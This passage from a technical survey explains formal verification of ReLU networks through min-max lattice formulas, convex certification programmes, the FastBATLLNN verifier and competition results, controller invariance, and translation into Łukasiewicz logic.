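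The analogy gives a proof of hardness. Each Boolean variable A becomes a number x between 0 and 1, "not A" becomes 1 − x, AND becomes minimum and OR becomes maximum. If some assignment makes the formula false, the resulting function is 0 at the corresponding corner of the cube. If the formula is always true, rounding the coordinates of any point to 0 or 1 makes some AND true, so each literal in that AND is at least 1/2 at the original point. The function's lowest value is therefore either 0 or at least 1/2, and even a rough estimate of it would settle whether the formula is always true. For instance, "(A and B) or not A" becomes max{min{x1, x2}, 1 − x1}, which is 0 at (1, 0). Adding "or not B" makes the formula always true and raises the lowest value to 1/2.

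A cheap bound is still available on the hard side. Since f is never below any of its terms, its lowest value is at least

max over i of min over j in Si of (lowest value of gj on X).

On the box above, the lowest values of g1 to g4 are −2, 0, −1 and 1, so the bound for h is max{−2, −1} = −1, which is exact here. But for max{x, 1 − x} on the interval from 0 to 1, the bound is 0, while the true lowest value is 1/2. An exact answer requires either the other form, which may be exponentially longer, or a search through cells. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* shows that this search takes time polynomial in the size of the network but exponential in the number of inputs.

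Certifying a two-class classifier requires a lower bound on f to prove that positive inputs stay positive, and an upper bound to prove that negative inputs stay negative. A single formula makes only one of these bounds easy to prove. A similar problem arises with several classes, because certifying class k requires lower bounds on differences such as fk − fl. If both scores are in min-max form, −fl is in max-min form, so the difference combines an easy part with a hard one.

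### One convex programme for all the terms

Anderson and colleagues believe they were the first to use min-max forms for robustness certification. They certify only one class, which they call the asymmetric setting, and so avoid the upper bound, which is hard to compute. In their example, someone attacking a car's image classifier wants to hide a pedestrian who is there, and has little reason to make it report one who isn't. Only images that contain a pedestrian then need a certificate, so a lower bound on the output is enough.

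Their method first replaces the choice of one input with the choice of a probability distribution over X, and minimises the expected output. The minimum stays the same, because an average can't be below the lowest value and a distribution concentrated at the lowest point attains it. This helps because the expected output is linear in the distribution, which makes the problem convex. However, the problem now has infinitely many variables, because a distribution over X can't in general be described by a finite list of numbers.

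A theorem from distributionally robust optimisation, which studies worst-case probability distributions, reduces the problem to M candidate inputs, one for each term. Let zi be the candidate for term vi and λi its probability. The expected output is then at most the sum of the products λi vi(zi), and the method minimises this sum. Multiplying two unknowns makes the sum non-convex, but substituting yi = λi zi removes the difficulty. If the literals of vi are aij·x + bij and each input can move by up to ε from x̄, the programme becomes

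minimise η1 + … + ηM subject to

- aij·yi + bij λi ≤ ηi for every i and j,
- every coordinate of yi − λi x̄ lies between −ελi and ελi,
- λ1 + … + λM = 1, and no λi is negative.

For a box this is a single linear programme, and for other convex sets it is a convex programme. The method also recovers the attack, since the input yi/λi is a worst case whenever λi > 0. On the example box, the two terms of h have lowest values −1 and 1, so the optimum puts all the probability on the first. The method then returns an input such as (0, 2), where h is −1. A solver may report a tiny positive λi that should be 0, and dividing by it gives a meaningless input, so one should check each recovered attack by running the model on it.

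Anderson and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The model is in min-max form.
- Convex inequalities define X.
- X is bounded, and the dual programme has a Slater point, a feasible point that satisfies all its nonlinear inequalities strictly. (The dual is a companion maximisation problem, and each of its feasible solutions proves a lower bound on f.)
- Every literal is the largest in its term at some input.

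The last assumption makes it possible to write the dual without listing the corners of a polyhedron, which is NP-hard in general. Checking this assumption takes one linear programme per literal, and deleting the literals that fail the check doesn't change the model.

A shorter argument also shows that the single programme is correct. For fixed probabilities, the best yi is λi times the point where vi is lowest. The objective is then a weighted average of the minimum values of the M functions vi, which is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest value. The single programme therefore gives the same answer as solving the M programmes separately. This argument needs X to be closed, bounded and non-empty, but it needs neither the Slater point nor the condition on the literals.

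Anderson and colleagues reject the direct approach because the choice of term is an integer variable, which they say makes the problem inefficient to solve in general. But this variable has only M possible values, so one can try them all by solving M convex programmes. For 15 terms and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each of these programmes has 785 variables, whereas the combined programme has 11,790. The combined programme is useful when a constraint links the candidates, which the separate programmes can't handle. For example, Anderson and colleagues point out that one could restrict the mean or other moments of the distribution to model an attacker who chooses inputs at random.

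### The two experiments

For both experiments, as mentioned earlier, Anderson and colleagues trained the min-max formula directly. They adjusted the coefficients of its literals by gradient descent.

The first model controls a simulated car that drives north towards an intersection while another car approaches from the west at constant speed. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of both cars, and it has ten terms of ten literals each. It learned to imitate a hand-written controller from 500 simulated trajectories. Anderson and colleagues then certified that it brakes whenever its own car is approaching the intersection and the other car is approaching or inside it. They also computed the weakest braking for a range of positions and speeds of the controlled car. The guaranteed braking is stronger when the car is closer to the intersection or moving faster.

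The proof covers infinitely many states, which no number of simulations could do. It shows that the car slows down, but not that it stops in time, since any negative acceleration satisfies the condition. The paper gives no running time for this experiment and no comparison with another verifier.

The second experiment distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s and certifies only the 3s.

| | Min-max model | ReLU network |
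|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15 terms of 15 literals | one hidden layer of 100 units |
| Coefficients | about 177,000 | about 79,000 |
| Largest attack radius in training | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Verifier | the convex programme | α,β-CROWN |
| Average time per image and radius | 0.48 s | 3.67 s |

α,β-CROWN is a leading general verifier, and 100 was the smallest number of hidden units that gave comparable accuracy on unaltered images. Anderson (2024), in *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, his doctoral dissertation, gives those accuracies as 97.8% and 98.0%. The certified accuracy appears only as a curve for radii up to about 0.2, without exact figures, and the min-max model has the higher curve.

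The higher curve is weak evidence about the verifiers, because both are exact if they run to completion. Apart from timeouts, the difference comes from the models, which were also trained with different radii. The times are better evidence, but they too come from different models, and the task is easy by current standards. Anderson and colleagues leave a fuller comparison of expressive power and the computation required to future work.

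Certification is fast here because the geometry is simple. The model classifies an image as an 8 when all the literals of some term are negative, so the 8s occupy at most 15 convex polyhedra with at most 15 faces each. Certifying a 3 means checking that a small cube around the image does not intersect any of them. This is easy even in 784 dimensions, because linear programmes of this size are routine. Anderson and colleagues find the largest safe radius by binary search, but they could find it directly by solving 15 linear programmes that minimise the radius ε.

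### Why conversion can't be cheap

The paper claims to be the first work on general ReLU networks and their alternative representations to give tight certificates in polynomial time. The certificates are tight because the bound is exact, but the running time is polynomial only in the length of the min-max formula. For an existing ReLU network, one first has to find that formula.

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that without nonlinear units the problem reduces to a linear programme, so the difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs. Guessing the state of every ReLU also leaves a linear programme, which *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses to show that the problem is in NP. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that it is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and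 one output.

A short construction shows why one hidden layer is enough. Take a Boolean formula in which every clause is an OR of three different variables or their negations, and all the clauses have to be true. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies such a formula is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. As before, let x stand for a variable and 1 − x for its negation, with every x between 0 and 1. Define F as the sum of

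- ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three values), for every clause, and
- min{x, 1 − x} = x − ReLU(2x − 1), for every variable.

The first part penalises false clauses and the second penalises values other than 0 and 1. F is 0 at any assignment that satisfies the formula. If no assignment satisfies it, F is at least 1 on the whole cube. In that case, rounding any point to the nearest corner gives an assignment that makes some clause false. At the original point, the values of that clause's three literals add up to at most the total distance that rounding moved its variables. The clause's penalty is at least 1 minus that distance, and the variables' penalties add up to at least that distance, so F is at least 1.

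*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses a similar encoding to test verifiers for bugs. It contains 50 formulas known to be satisfiable and 50 known to be unsatisfiable, with up to 100 variables.

If a program could convert every ReLU network to min-max form in polynomial time, the formula for F would have polynomial length. Solving its M linear programmes would then give the lowest value of F, and so solve 3-SAT, in polynomial time. This would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The convex programme therefore moves the difficulty of verifying ReLU networks into the conversion.

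The repeated tent map already showed, without any unproved assumption, that some networks have only exponentially long formulas. The 3-SAT argument also shows that a short formula can be hard to find even when one exists. Consider min{F, 1}, which takes one more ReLU unit in a second hidden layer. If no assignment satisfies the Boolean formula, this function is 1 on the whole cube, so its shortest min-max form is the single literal 1. A converter that was fast whenever a short min-max formula existed would then find one quickly, so if it ran past the time allowed for a one-literal answer, the Boolean formula would have to be satisfiable. The existence of such a converter would again imply P = NP.

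Approximation doesn't avoid the problem either. A min-max formula within 0.4 of min{F, 1} everywhere on the cube would have a minimum of at most 0.4 in the satisfiable case and at least 0.6 in the unsatisfiable case, so it would still distinguish the two cases. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

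Conversion by listing regions takes polynomial time when the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, but the exponent grows with both. Froese and colleagues show that the growth with the number of inputs is essentially unavoidable, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. They prove that, even for one hidden layer, deciding whether the output is ever positive takes time with an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Given a max-min form, we can answer that question by solving one linear programme per term, so the same lower bound applies to conversion.

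Training a min-max model directly avoids the conversion, and none of these results rule out good models of this kind. However, such a model can represent only functions with a short formula. It is an open question whether these functions are enough for tasks harder than telling 3s from 8s. Anderson's dissertation still leaves more efficient conversion to future work, and no later publication appears to extend the method or repeat the comparison.

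### How general verifiers handle the same task

General verifiers work on the layered network and begin with bounds that are quick to compute but may be loose. A common starting point is to replace each ReLU by a convex set that contains its graph. For an input z between −1 and 1 and an output y, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) gives the triangle

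y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ (z + 1)/2.

With every ReLU replaced in this way, finding the network's lowest output becomes a linear programme. Its solution is a valid lower bound, but it may be too low because the relaxation leaves out some of the dependencies between units.

The network h is an example. Let X be the line segment where x1 = x2 and both lie between −1 and 1. The two ReLU outputs are equal there, so h is 1 on the whole segment. The relaxation allows the first unit to output 0 and the second to output 1/2 when both inputs are 0, so its lower bound on h is 1/2. Its upper bound is 3/2 for the same reason. The min-max and max-min forms both give exactly 1, because their literals combine the two units' effects.

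Verifiers remove such errors by branch and bound. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, they split X into a part where some ReLU is on and a part where it is off, and compute new bounds on each part. For the segment, splitting at x1 = 0 fixes both units and makes the bounds exact. In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with every undecided unit. α,β-CROWN combines this search with linear bounds that it passes through the layers on a GPU and tightens by gradient ascent.

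α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers counted one incorrect result. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for attacks and computes bounds but never branches, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. The two tools differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that branching matters much more for proving properties than for finding violations.

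The competition's networks vary widely in size. One set of 1,080 problems, each with a 20-second time limit, uses networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units. These networks have about 4,000 parameters, fewer than the ReLU network in Anderson and colleagues' comparison. The largest image classifier has 138 million parameters. Some of its problems alter only a single pixel, so success on them doesn't mean a verifier can handle every property of such a large network.

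Exact verification is still slow for some networks trained to be robust. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 properties each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or about 5%. The highest proportion of undecided properties was 14.33%, for a wide convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

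## Verifying two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network needs no conversion before verification, because its weights already contain the literals and terms of a max-min formula. Solving one linear programme per term gives its upper bounds. Lower bounds are hard to check in max-min form when there are many inputs, but for a fixed number of inputs, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

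### Cutting the input space at a threshold

Suppose we want to prove that f ≥ c on a convex set X of allowed inputs, where f has M terms built from N literals. Checking every choice of one literal from each term takes exponentially many linear programmes, but most of these choices are redundant or impossible if the terms share a small set of literals.

Each non-constant literal equals c on a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the input space into cells. Within a cell, each literal stays on one side of c. A term is below c if at least one of its literals is, so f is below c on a cell exactly when every term has a literal below c there. If no such cell meets X, then f ≥ c holds on X. Points on the hyperplanes need no separate check if X has an interior, because f is continuous, so if it were below c at one of these points, it would also be below c at nearby points inside a cell.

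N literals in n inputs give at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) cells, the same bound as for the linear regions of one hidden layer. Fifty literals therefore give at most 1,276 cells for two inputs, but about 1.3 × 10^10 for ten. At 10,000 cells per second, the two-input case takes about an eighth of a second and the ten-input case takes about 15 days.

These cells are coarser than the fixed-order cells in the proof of Ovchinnikov's theorem, which need a hyperplane for every pair of literals. With 50 literals and two inputs, there can be up to 750,926 fixed-order cells. Checking the coarser cells only determines whether f goes below one threshold c. Finding the lowest value of f requires repeating the check with different thresholds, but if each check halves the remaining range, twenty checks narrow it to about a millionth of its original width.

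For the example network h = max{min{g1, g2}, min{g3, g4}} and c = 0, the literal g4 = 1 is always positive, so it gives no hyperplane. The other three literals are zero on the lines x2 = x1 + 1, x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, which divide the plane into seven cells.

| g1 | g2 | g3 | Point in the cell | min{g1, g2} | min{g3, g4} | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | (0, 0) | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | (2, 2) | + | − | + |
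| + | − | + | (−2, −2) | − | + | + |
| − | + | + | (−0.8, 0.5) | − | + | + |
| − | − | + | (−2, 0) | − | + | + |
| − | + | − | (0, 2) | − | − | − |
| − | − | − | (−2, 2) | − | − | − |

The eighth pattern, with only g1 positive, cannot occur because g1 = g2 + g3 − 1. The line x1 = −1 divides the wedge where h is negative into the last two cells. The square with both inputs between 0 and 1 meets neither cell, so h ≥ 0 holds there. The property fails on the box with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 2, which contains (0, 2).

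### The complexity theorems

Ferlez and Shoukry published the first polynomial-time results of this kind in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. They proved that two-level lattice networks and networks with one hidden layer can be verified in time polynomial in the number of units when the numbers of inputs and outputs are fixed. The set of inputs and the set of permitted outputs can each be any bounded convex polyhedron, so a condition can involve several outputs at once.

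Both proofs cut the input space into cells on which the network is affine, then solve one linear programme per cell for each face of the output polyhedron. With one hidden layer, the cuts are the hyperplanes where a unit switches on or off. In a two-level lattice network, they are the hyperplanes where two literals are equal, so the cells are the fixed-order cells. The cells must also be found efficiently, since k hyperplanes have 2^k possible patterns of sides, most of which usually correspond to no cell. Ferlez and Shoukry use reverse search, an algorithm by Avis and Fukuda that moves from cell to cell and takes polynomial time for each one.

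These results do not contradict the NP-completeness of verification, because the number of inputs appears in the exponent of both running times.

*Fast BATLLNN*, by Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, later introduced a faster verifier, FastBATLLNN, which uses the threshold cells for lower bounds and one feasibility problem per term for upper bounds. The table compares the worst-case running times for one output and one output inequality, ignoring constant factors. LP(*a*) is the time to solve a linear programme with *a* constraints and *n* variables, and *X* has *p* faces.

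| Network and property | Worst-case running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of w units, any linear output condition | n² · w^(n+2) / n! · LP(w + p) |
| Two-level lattice network, any linear output condition | n · M · N^(2n+3) / n! · LP(N² + p) |
| Two-level lattice network, f ≥ c with FastBATLLNN | M · N^(n+3) / n! · LP(N + p) |
| Two-level lattice network, f ≤ c with FastBATLLNN | M · N · LP(N + p) |

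For two-level lattice networks, the threshold cells reduce the leading part of the exponent from 2n to n. No exponent in the last row contains n, because an upper bound needs no cells.

### How FastBATLLNN works

The tool accepts only box-shaped output conditions, which confine each output to its own interval, such as 0 ≤ f1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ f2 ≤ 3. It can check each bound by comparing literals with a constant. A condition such as f1 ≥ f2 compares two changing quantities, so knowing which literals exceed a constant does not determine whether it holds. The tool therefore cannot directly check that one class has a higher score than another. Ferlez and colleagues suggest handling more complicated conditions by combining several boxes.

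Proving that the outputs stay inside a safe box also differs from proving that they stay outside an unsafe one. To stay outside, only one output needs to be outside its interval, but which one can vary with the input. The bounds therefore can't be checked separately, and *Fast BATLLNN* leaves this case to future work.

To check a lower bound, the tool searches the cells level by level:

1. Start in one cell and record which side of every hyperplane it lies on.
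2. Use linear programmes to find the neighbouring cells, each of which lies across a single hyperplane.
3. Divide the cells of the current level among the processors, which look for the next level in parallel. A cell's level is the number of hyperplanes that separate it from the starting cell.
4. Stop with a violation if some cell in X has a literal below the threshold in every term. If the search runs out of cells, the bound holds.

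For h, a search from the cell containing (0, 0) finds three cells on the first level, two on the second and one on the third. The cell containing (0, 2) is on the second level, so the search can stop without visiting the cell on the third.

Reverse search uses little memory, but it explores one branch at a time and is hard to run in parallel. Sorting the cells into levels avoids storing every cell found, because the search never returns to a finished level. The tool also adds the faces of X to the hyperplanes and ignores cells outside X.

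The matching rule in step 4 follows from the paper's formula for a violation, but the paper's text and pseudocode each give a different rule. The text only requires each literal below the threshold to belong to some term, which is true of every literal in use. The pseudocode requires a literal to belong to all the terms. No literal of h is in both terms, so the pseudocode would miss the violation at (0, 2). The tool presumably uses the correct rule, since its answers matched those of two other verifiers in an international competition.

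### Speed on random networks

*Fast BATLLNN* compares its verifier with three general verifiers on 240 random networks with two inputs and one output. N and M were equal and ranged from 8 to 64, with 30 networks of each size. Both inputs ranged from −2 to 2, and each problem had a 300-second time limit.

| Verifier | Problems solved | Average speed-up of FastBATLLNN, 4 cores | Average speed-up, 24 cores |
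|---|---|---|---|
| FastBATLLNN | 240 | | |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 times | 435 times |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 times | 500 times |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 times | 1,370 times |

FastBATLLNN solved all 240 problems in 17 seconds on four cores. The earlier method with fixed-order cells took hundreds or thousands of seconds on networks with 64 literals, although for somewhat different properties.

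The comparison puts the general verifiers at a disadvantage. Most of them could not accept a network with separate parallel branches, so Ferlez and colleagues merged the branches into ordinary layers and filled the missing connections with zeros. As a result, the competition's versions of these networks have up to 67 million parameters. A formula with two inputs, 64 literals and 64 terms needs only 192 coefficients, plus 4,096 yes-or-no entries to record which literals belong to which terms. FastBATLLNN works directly from this short description. The paper also mentions no GPU, which α,β-CROWN uses to compute its bounds faster. The speed-ups therefore reflect the advantage of knowing and using the formula as well as the quality of the search.

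The choice of properties also makes many of the problems easy. For each network, Ferlez and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs, drew a threshold from an interval twice as wide as the sampled range, and chose the direction of the inequality at random. About half of the thresholds should fall inside the sampled range, where one of the samples already disproves the property. Of the rest, about half should be false for every input. Only about a quarter of the properties should therefore be true, and half of those are upper bounds, which can be verified without searching the cells. That leaves about 30 of the 240 problems that require a complete search of the cells.

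Two further tests measured how the tool scales, with 20 networks of each size, 32 cores and the same time limit. In the first, N and M were 64 and the number of inputs rose from 1 to 30. The median time increased, but no run timed out. The cell formula allows up to about 6.5 × 10^18 cells for 30 inputs, so the tool must have searched far fewer than that. Ferlez and colleagues suspect that their random networks stop getting harder to verify as inputs are added.

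In the second test, with 15 inputs, N and M rose together from 16 to 512. Time-outs became more common as the networks grew, except at the largest size. The researchers ran out of memory when sampling outputs at that size, so they used the thresholds from the networks with 256 literals, which may have made the problems easier.

### Results in the verification competition

Ferlez turned the 240 networks into a benchmark, tllverifybench, for the annual neural network verification competition. Its time budget allows 32 of them. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reported the following results.

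| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastBATLLNN | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| PyRAT | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Marabou | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| nnenum | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| NNV | 1 | 16 | 17 |

Nearly all the tools found the counterexamples, so they differed mainly in what they could prove. The three-way tie shows that two general verifiers could solve these problems without special knowledge of the architecture, but not that they were as fast as FastBATLLNN, because the rules gave no bonus for speed. FastBATLLNN ran without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used one. FastBATLLNN came last in the overall ranking because it could enter only this benchmark.

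*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools. General tools such as CORA, nnenum and PyRAT still entered tllverifybench, but FastBATLLNN was not among the seven. In the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues kept the benchmark in the main track, with 32 networks and a total limit of 5.3 hours, or about ten minutes per problem. All 13 tools entered it, but FastBATLLNN was again absent, so neither edition compares current general verifiers with this specialised one.

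### Controllers that stay within safe limits

A controller acts repeatedly, so bounding its output for one set of states does not prove that the whole system is safe. One way to prove safety is to find a forward invariant set of safe states, meaning a set that the system never leaves once inside. If this set contains every possible starting state, the system is always safe.

Take a system with one state variable x, whose next state is 1.5x + u. The controller sets u to −x but cannot go above 1 or below −1:

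u = max{−1, min{1, −x}}.

The control u is affine on each fixed-order cell, so the next state is affine there too. The next state is 0.5x for x between −1 and 1, 1.5x − 1 for x above 1, and 1.5x + 1 for x below −1. If x is between −2 and 2, so is the next state, so this interval is forward invariant.

Bounding the state and the control separately would not prove this. On the same interval, 1.5x lies between −3 and 3 and u lies between −1 and 1, so the separate bounds allow a next state anywhere from −4 to 4. They ignore the fact that the controller pushes down when x is large. With a single control input, one can keep this connection by adding 1.5x to every literal:

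next state = max{1.5x − 1, min{1.5x + 1, 0.5x}}.

This is again a max-min form with the same number of literals and terms, so the threshold method applies and gives the exact bounds −2 and 2. For a linear system with several state variables and one control input, the same approach works for each coordinate of the next state, although a coordinate that depends negatively on u gives a min-max form. With several control inputs, each coordinate is a sum of several max-min forms, and writing that sum as one form multiplies their numbers of terms. The method with fixed-order cells avoids this multiplication.

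The same calculation gives reachable sets, the sets of states that a system can be in after a given number of steps. A linear system maps the part of X in each fixed-order cell to a polyhedron, and the union of these polyhedra is the exact reachable set after one step. The number of polyhedra can multiply at every step, so longer calculations usually have to replace the union with a simpler set, such as a box around it. That box may include states the system cannot reach, and the error can grow with each step. Ferlez and colleagues give reachability as one reason for making their tool fast, since a single analysis can call the verifier many times.

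Formulas for real control problems can be small enough for this. The pendulum formula that Xu, Lou and colleagues built from samples has four state variables and 13 pieces, so it has at most 1,093 threshold cells. Their formula for a system with ten state variables has 16 pieces and at most 58,651 threshold cells.

There is less published evidence on invariance. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry tested invariance for random linear systems with two state variables, random lattice controllers and random polyhedra. None of the polyhedra was invariant, and the program usually found a counterexample early. The running times therefore show how quickly it can reject a polyhedron that isn't invariant, but not how long it takes to prove invariance.

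When a check fails, the formula also helps identify which term to change. In the example above, the interval from −3 to 3 is not invariant, because a state of 3 leads to 3.5. At x = 3, the terms of u are −1 and min{1, −3} = −3, so the literal −1 determines the control. Changing it to −1.5 makes the next state 3, and changing the literal 1 to 1.5 fixes the same problem at −3. The whole interval is then invariant, provided the motor or valve can deliver the stronger control.

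*Safe-by-Repair* uses convex optimisation to repair unsafe two-level lattice controllers. The lattice formula suits this approach because a literal's value at a fixed state is a linear function of its coefficients, so a requirement such as "this literal must be at most −1.5 at x = 3" is a linear constraint on the new coefficients. Lowering the output at a state requires lowering every term that is above the target there, whereas raising one term is enough to raise the output.

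However, a repair at one state can also change the control at other states. In the example, the control at x = 1.2 changes from −1 to −1.2. This is harmless here, but in general either the repair has to include constraints that protect the states already known to be safe, or a verifier has to check those states again.

### What the restriction costs

A two-level lattice network can represent any piecewise-linear function, but it may need far more units than a deep network. Ferlez and Shoukry acknowledge that their theorems express verification time in terms of the network's size, not the function's complexity. For the repeated tent maps, the max-min form is exponentially larger than the deep network, and verification time is polynomial only in that larger size.

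The format can also save space, because a literal needs to appear only once in the first layer even if the function equals it on many separate regions. *Fast BATLLNN* suggests that fast verification is very likely worth any loss of efficiency, but it does not measure that loss or study the conversion of deep networks.

The number of inputs is a more basic limit. If there are at least as many inputs as literals, the hyperplanes can produce all 2^N patterns of sides, and the cell formula gives no reduction. The min-max model that Anderson and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has 225 literals and 784 inputs, so its hard side could have up to 2^225 cells, or about 5 × 10^67. This is far more than the number of ways to choose one literal from each term, which is already too large to search directly. Cells are useful when a few inputs feed many terms that share literals, as in small controllers.

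### How well these networks train

Since conversion takes so much computation, the architecture is most useful if engineers can train it directly. The verification experiments provide no evidence about whether they can, because Ferlez and his colleagues generated all their networks at random. In their later scaling tests, each term contained about half of the literals on average, and a trained network might look quite different.

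The car controller and digit classifier of Anderson and colleagues are the best available evidence on training min-max formulas by gradient descent. Both learned their tasks, which shows that gradient descent can work for formulas with 10 to 15 terms on easy problems. The experiments do not show how well it would work with thousands of literals or on harder problems.

Two-level lattice networks may be hard to train because, apart from ties, the output at each training example equals a single literal, so the example changes only that literal's coefficients. In an ordinary ReLU network, one example usually updates the weights of many units. A literal that is never active on the training data receives no updates from the prediction error and may remain unused.

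Gradient descent also cannot directly adjust which literals belong to which terms, because each assignment is a yes-or-no choice. A designer can fix the assignment in advance or give every term its own literals. Separate literals remove the need to choose, but they increase N from the number of distinct pieces to the number of terms times the literals per term. With two inputs and 15 terms of 15 literals each, this gives up to 25,426 threshold cells, compared with 121 if all the terms shared the same 15 literals.

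## Translating networks into logic

In a max-min formula, minimum behaves like AND and maximum like OR, but the literals are ordinary numbers, not truth values. Łukasiewicz logic removes this difference because its truth values are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Each of its formulas computes a piecewise-linear function. Conversely, every ReLU network with rational weights whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1 can be translated into the logic. Researchers want such translations mainly so that solvers for the logic could verify properties of the network.

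### The connectives

Negation and the connective ⊕ are basic, and the others are abbreviations for combinations of them.

| Formula | Read as | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x | not x | 1 − x |
| x ⊕ y | strong or | min{1, x + y} |
| x ⊙ y | strong and | max{0, x + y − 1} |
| x → y | x implies y | min{1, 1 − x + y} |
| x ↔ y | x is equivalent to y | 1 minus the distance between x and y |
| x ∨ y | weak or | max{x, y} |
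| x ∧ y | weak and | min{x, y} |

The definition of maximum is x ∨ y = ¬(¬x ⊕ y) ⊕ y. The term ¬(¬x ⊕ y) equals max{0, x − y}, and adding y gives the larger of the two numbers. Networks compute a maximum in the same way, as y + ReLU(x − y). Minimum follows by negation, since x ∧ y = ¬(¬x ∨ ¬y).

A valuation assigns a truth value to each variable and satisfies a formula if it gives the formula the value 1. The implication x → y has the value 1 exactly when x ≤ y, and x ↔ y exactly when x = y, so formulas can express inequalities and equations.

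The example network h is closely related to one of these connectives, →. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, h equals 1 + x1 − x2, and capping this at 1 gives the value of x2 → x1.

### McNaughton's theorem

Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that the formulas of Łukasiewicz logic compute exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions from the unit cube to the interval from 0 to 1 whose pieces have integer coefficients, including the constant term. The easy direction is showing that every formula computes such a function, since the connectives only add, subtract and clip, and so never produce a fractional coefficient.

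The max-min form gives the other direction. Let σ(z) = max{0, min{1, z}} be the function that clips z to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping never reverses the order of two numbers, so clipping every literal of a max-min formula has the same effect as clipping its final value. That value already lies between 0 and 1, so nothing changes. It remains to find a logical formula for each clipped literal and join them with ∧ and ∨. For the tent map T(x) = min{2x, 2 − 2x}, the result is

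(x ⊕ x) ∧ (¬x ⊕ ¬x).

For longer literals, the following rule removes one copy of a variable x at a time:

σ(g + x) = (σ(g) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(g + 1).

A negative coefficient needs no separate rule, because −x = ¬x − 1. Applying the rule repeatedly turns σ(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1) into x1 ⊙ (x3 ⊙ ¬x2). However, each use of the rule leaves two clipped functions to translate. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, show that the final formula contains at most 2^m − 1 occurrences of variables, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the variables' coefficients. Large weights can therefore make even a single literal very long.

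### Allowing fractions

Trained weights are rarely integers, and plain formulas cannot express even x/3. Every formula has the value 0 or 1 when all its variables are 0 or 1, but x/3 is 1/3 at x = 1.

One solution is to add connectives. Rational Łukasiewicz logic has a division operator δn for every positive integer n, so δ3x has the value x/3. For real weights, a further extension allows multiplication by any real number from 0 to 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) credits Amato, Di Nola and Gerla with connecting the rational version to neural networks, and Di Nola, Gerla and Leustean with doing the same for the real version.

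The other solution keeps the plain logic but adds side conditions. Preto and Finger call it representation modulo satisfiability. A pair ⟨φ, Φ⟩ represents a function, where φ is a formula and Φ is a set of formulas that every valuation has to satisfy. Φ may contain auxiliary variables, as long as some valuation satisfies it for every input and all such valuations give φ the correct value. For x/3, φ is a single variable z and Φ contains three formulas:

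- c ↔ ¬(c ⊕ c), which forces c to be 1/3
- z ⊕ z ⊕ z ↔ x, which means min{1, 3z} = x
- z → c, which means z ≤ 1/3

The first two formulas determine z whenever x is below 1. At x = 1, the second formula holds for every z from 1/3 to 1, so the third is needed to exclude the larger values.

Side conditions also shorten the formulas for large multiples. Writing 1,000z with ⊕ takes 1,000 copies of z. Auxiliary variables can instead hold z, 2z, 4z and so on up to 512z (each capped at 1), and adding six of these ten variables gives 1,000z. The formula's length then grows with the number of digits in the coefficient.

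With fractions available, all four pieces of h can appear in a formula. Let x1 and x2 range from −1 to 1, and let y1 = (x1 + 1)/2 and y2 = (x2 + 1)/2, so that the new inputs lie between 0 and 1. Half of h also lies between 0 and 1, and its max-min form is

h/2 = max{min{1/2 + y1 − y2, y1}, min{1 − y2, 1/2}}.

The only fraction is 1/2. The side condition c ↔ ¬c gives c this value, and the formula is

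(L ∧ y1) ∨ (¬y2 ∧ c), where L = ((c ⊙ ¬y2) ⊕ y1) ⊙ (c ⊕ ¬y2).

L is the clipped version of the literal 1/2 + y1 − y2. At x = (1, 0.5), which corresponds to y = (1, 0.75), h is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.75.

Preto and Finger's first translation of whole networks works this way. It starts from the region-by-region max-min form and represents every clipped literal modulo satisfiability. This step takes polynomial time in the length of the region list. As with the region procedure, however, the list can be exponentially long, and the result is guaranteed to be exact only when the lattice property holds.

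### Translating one neuron at a time

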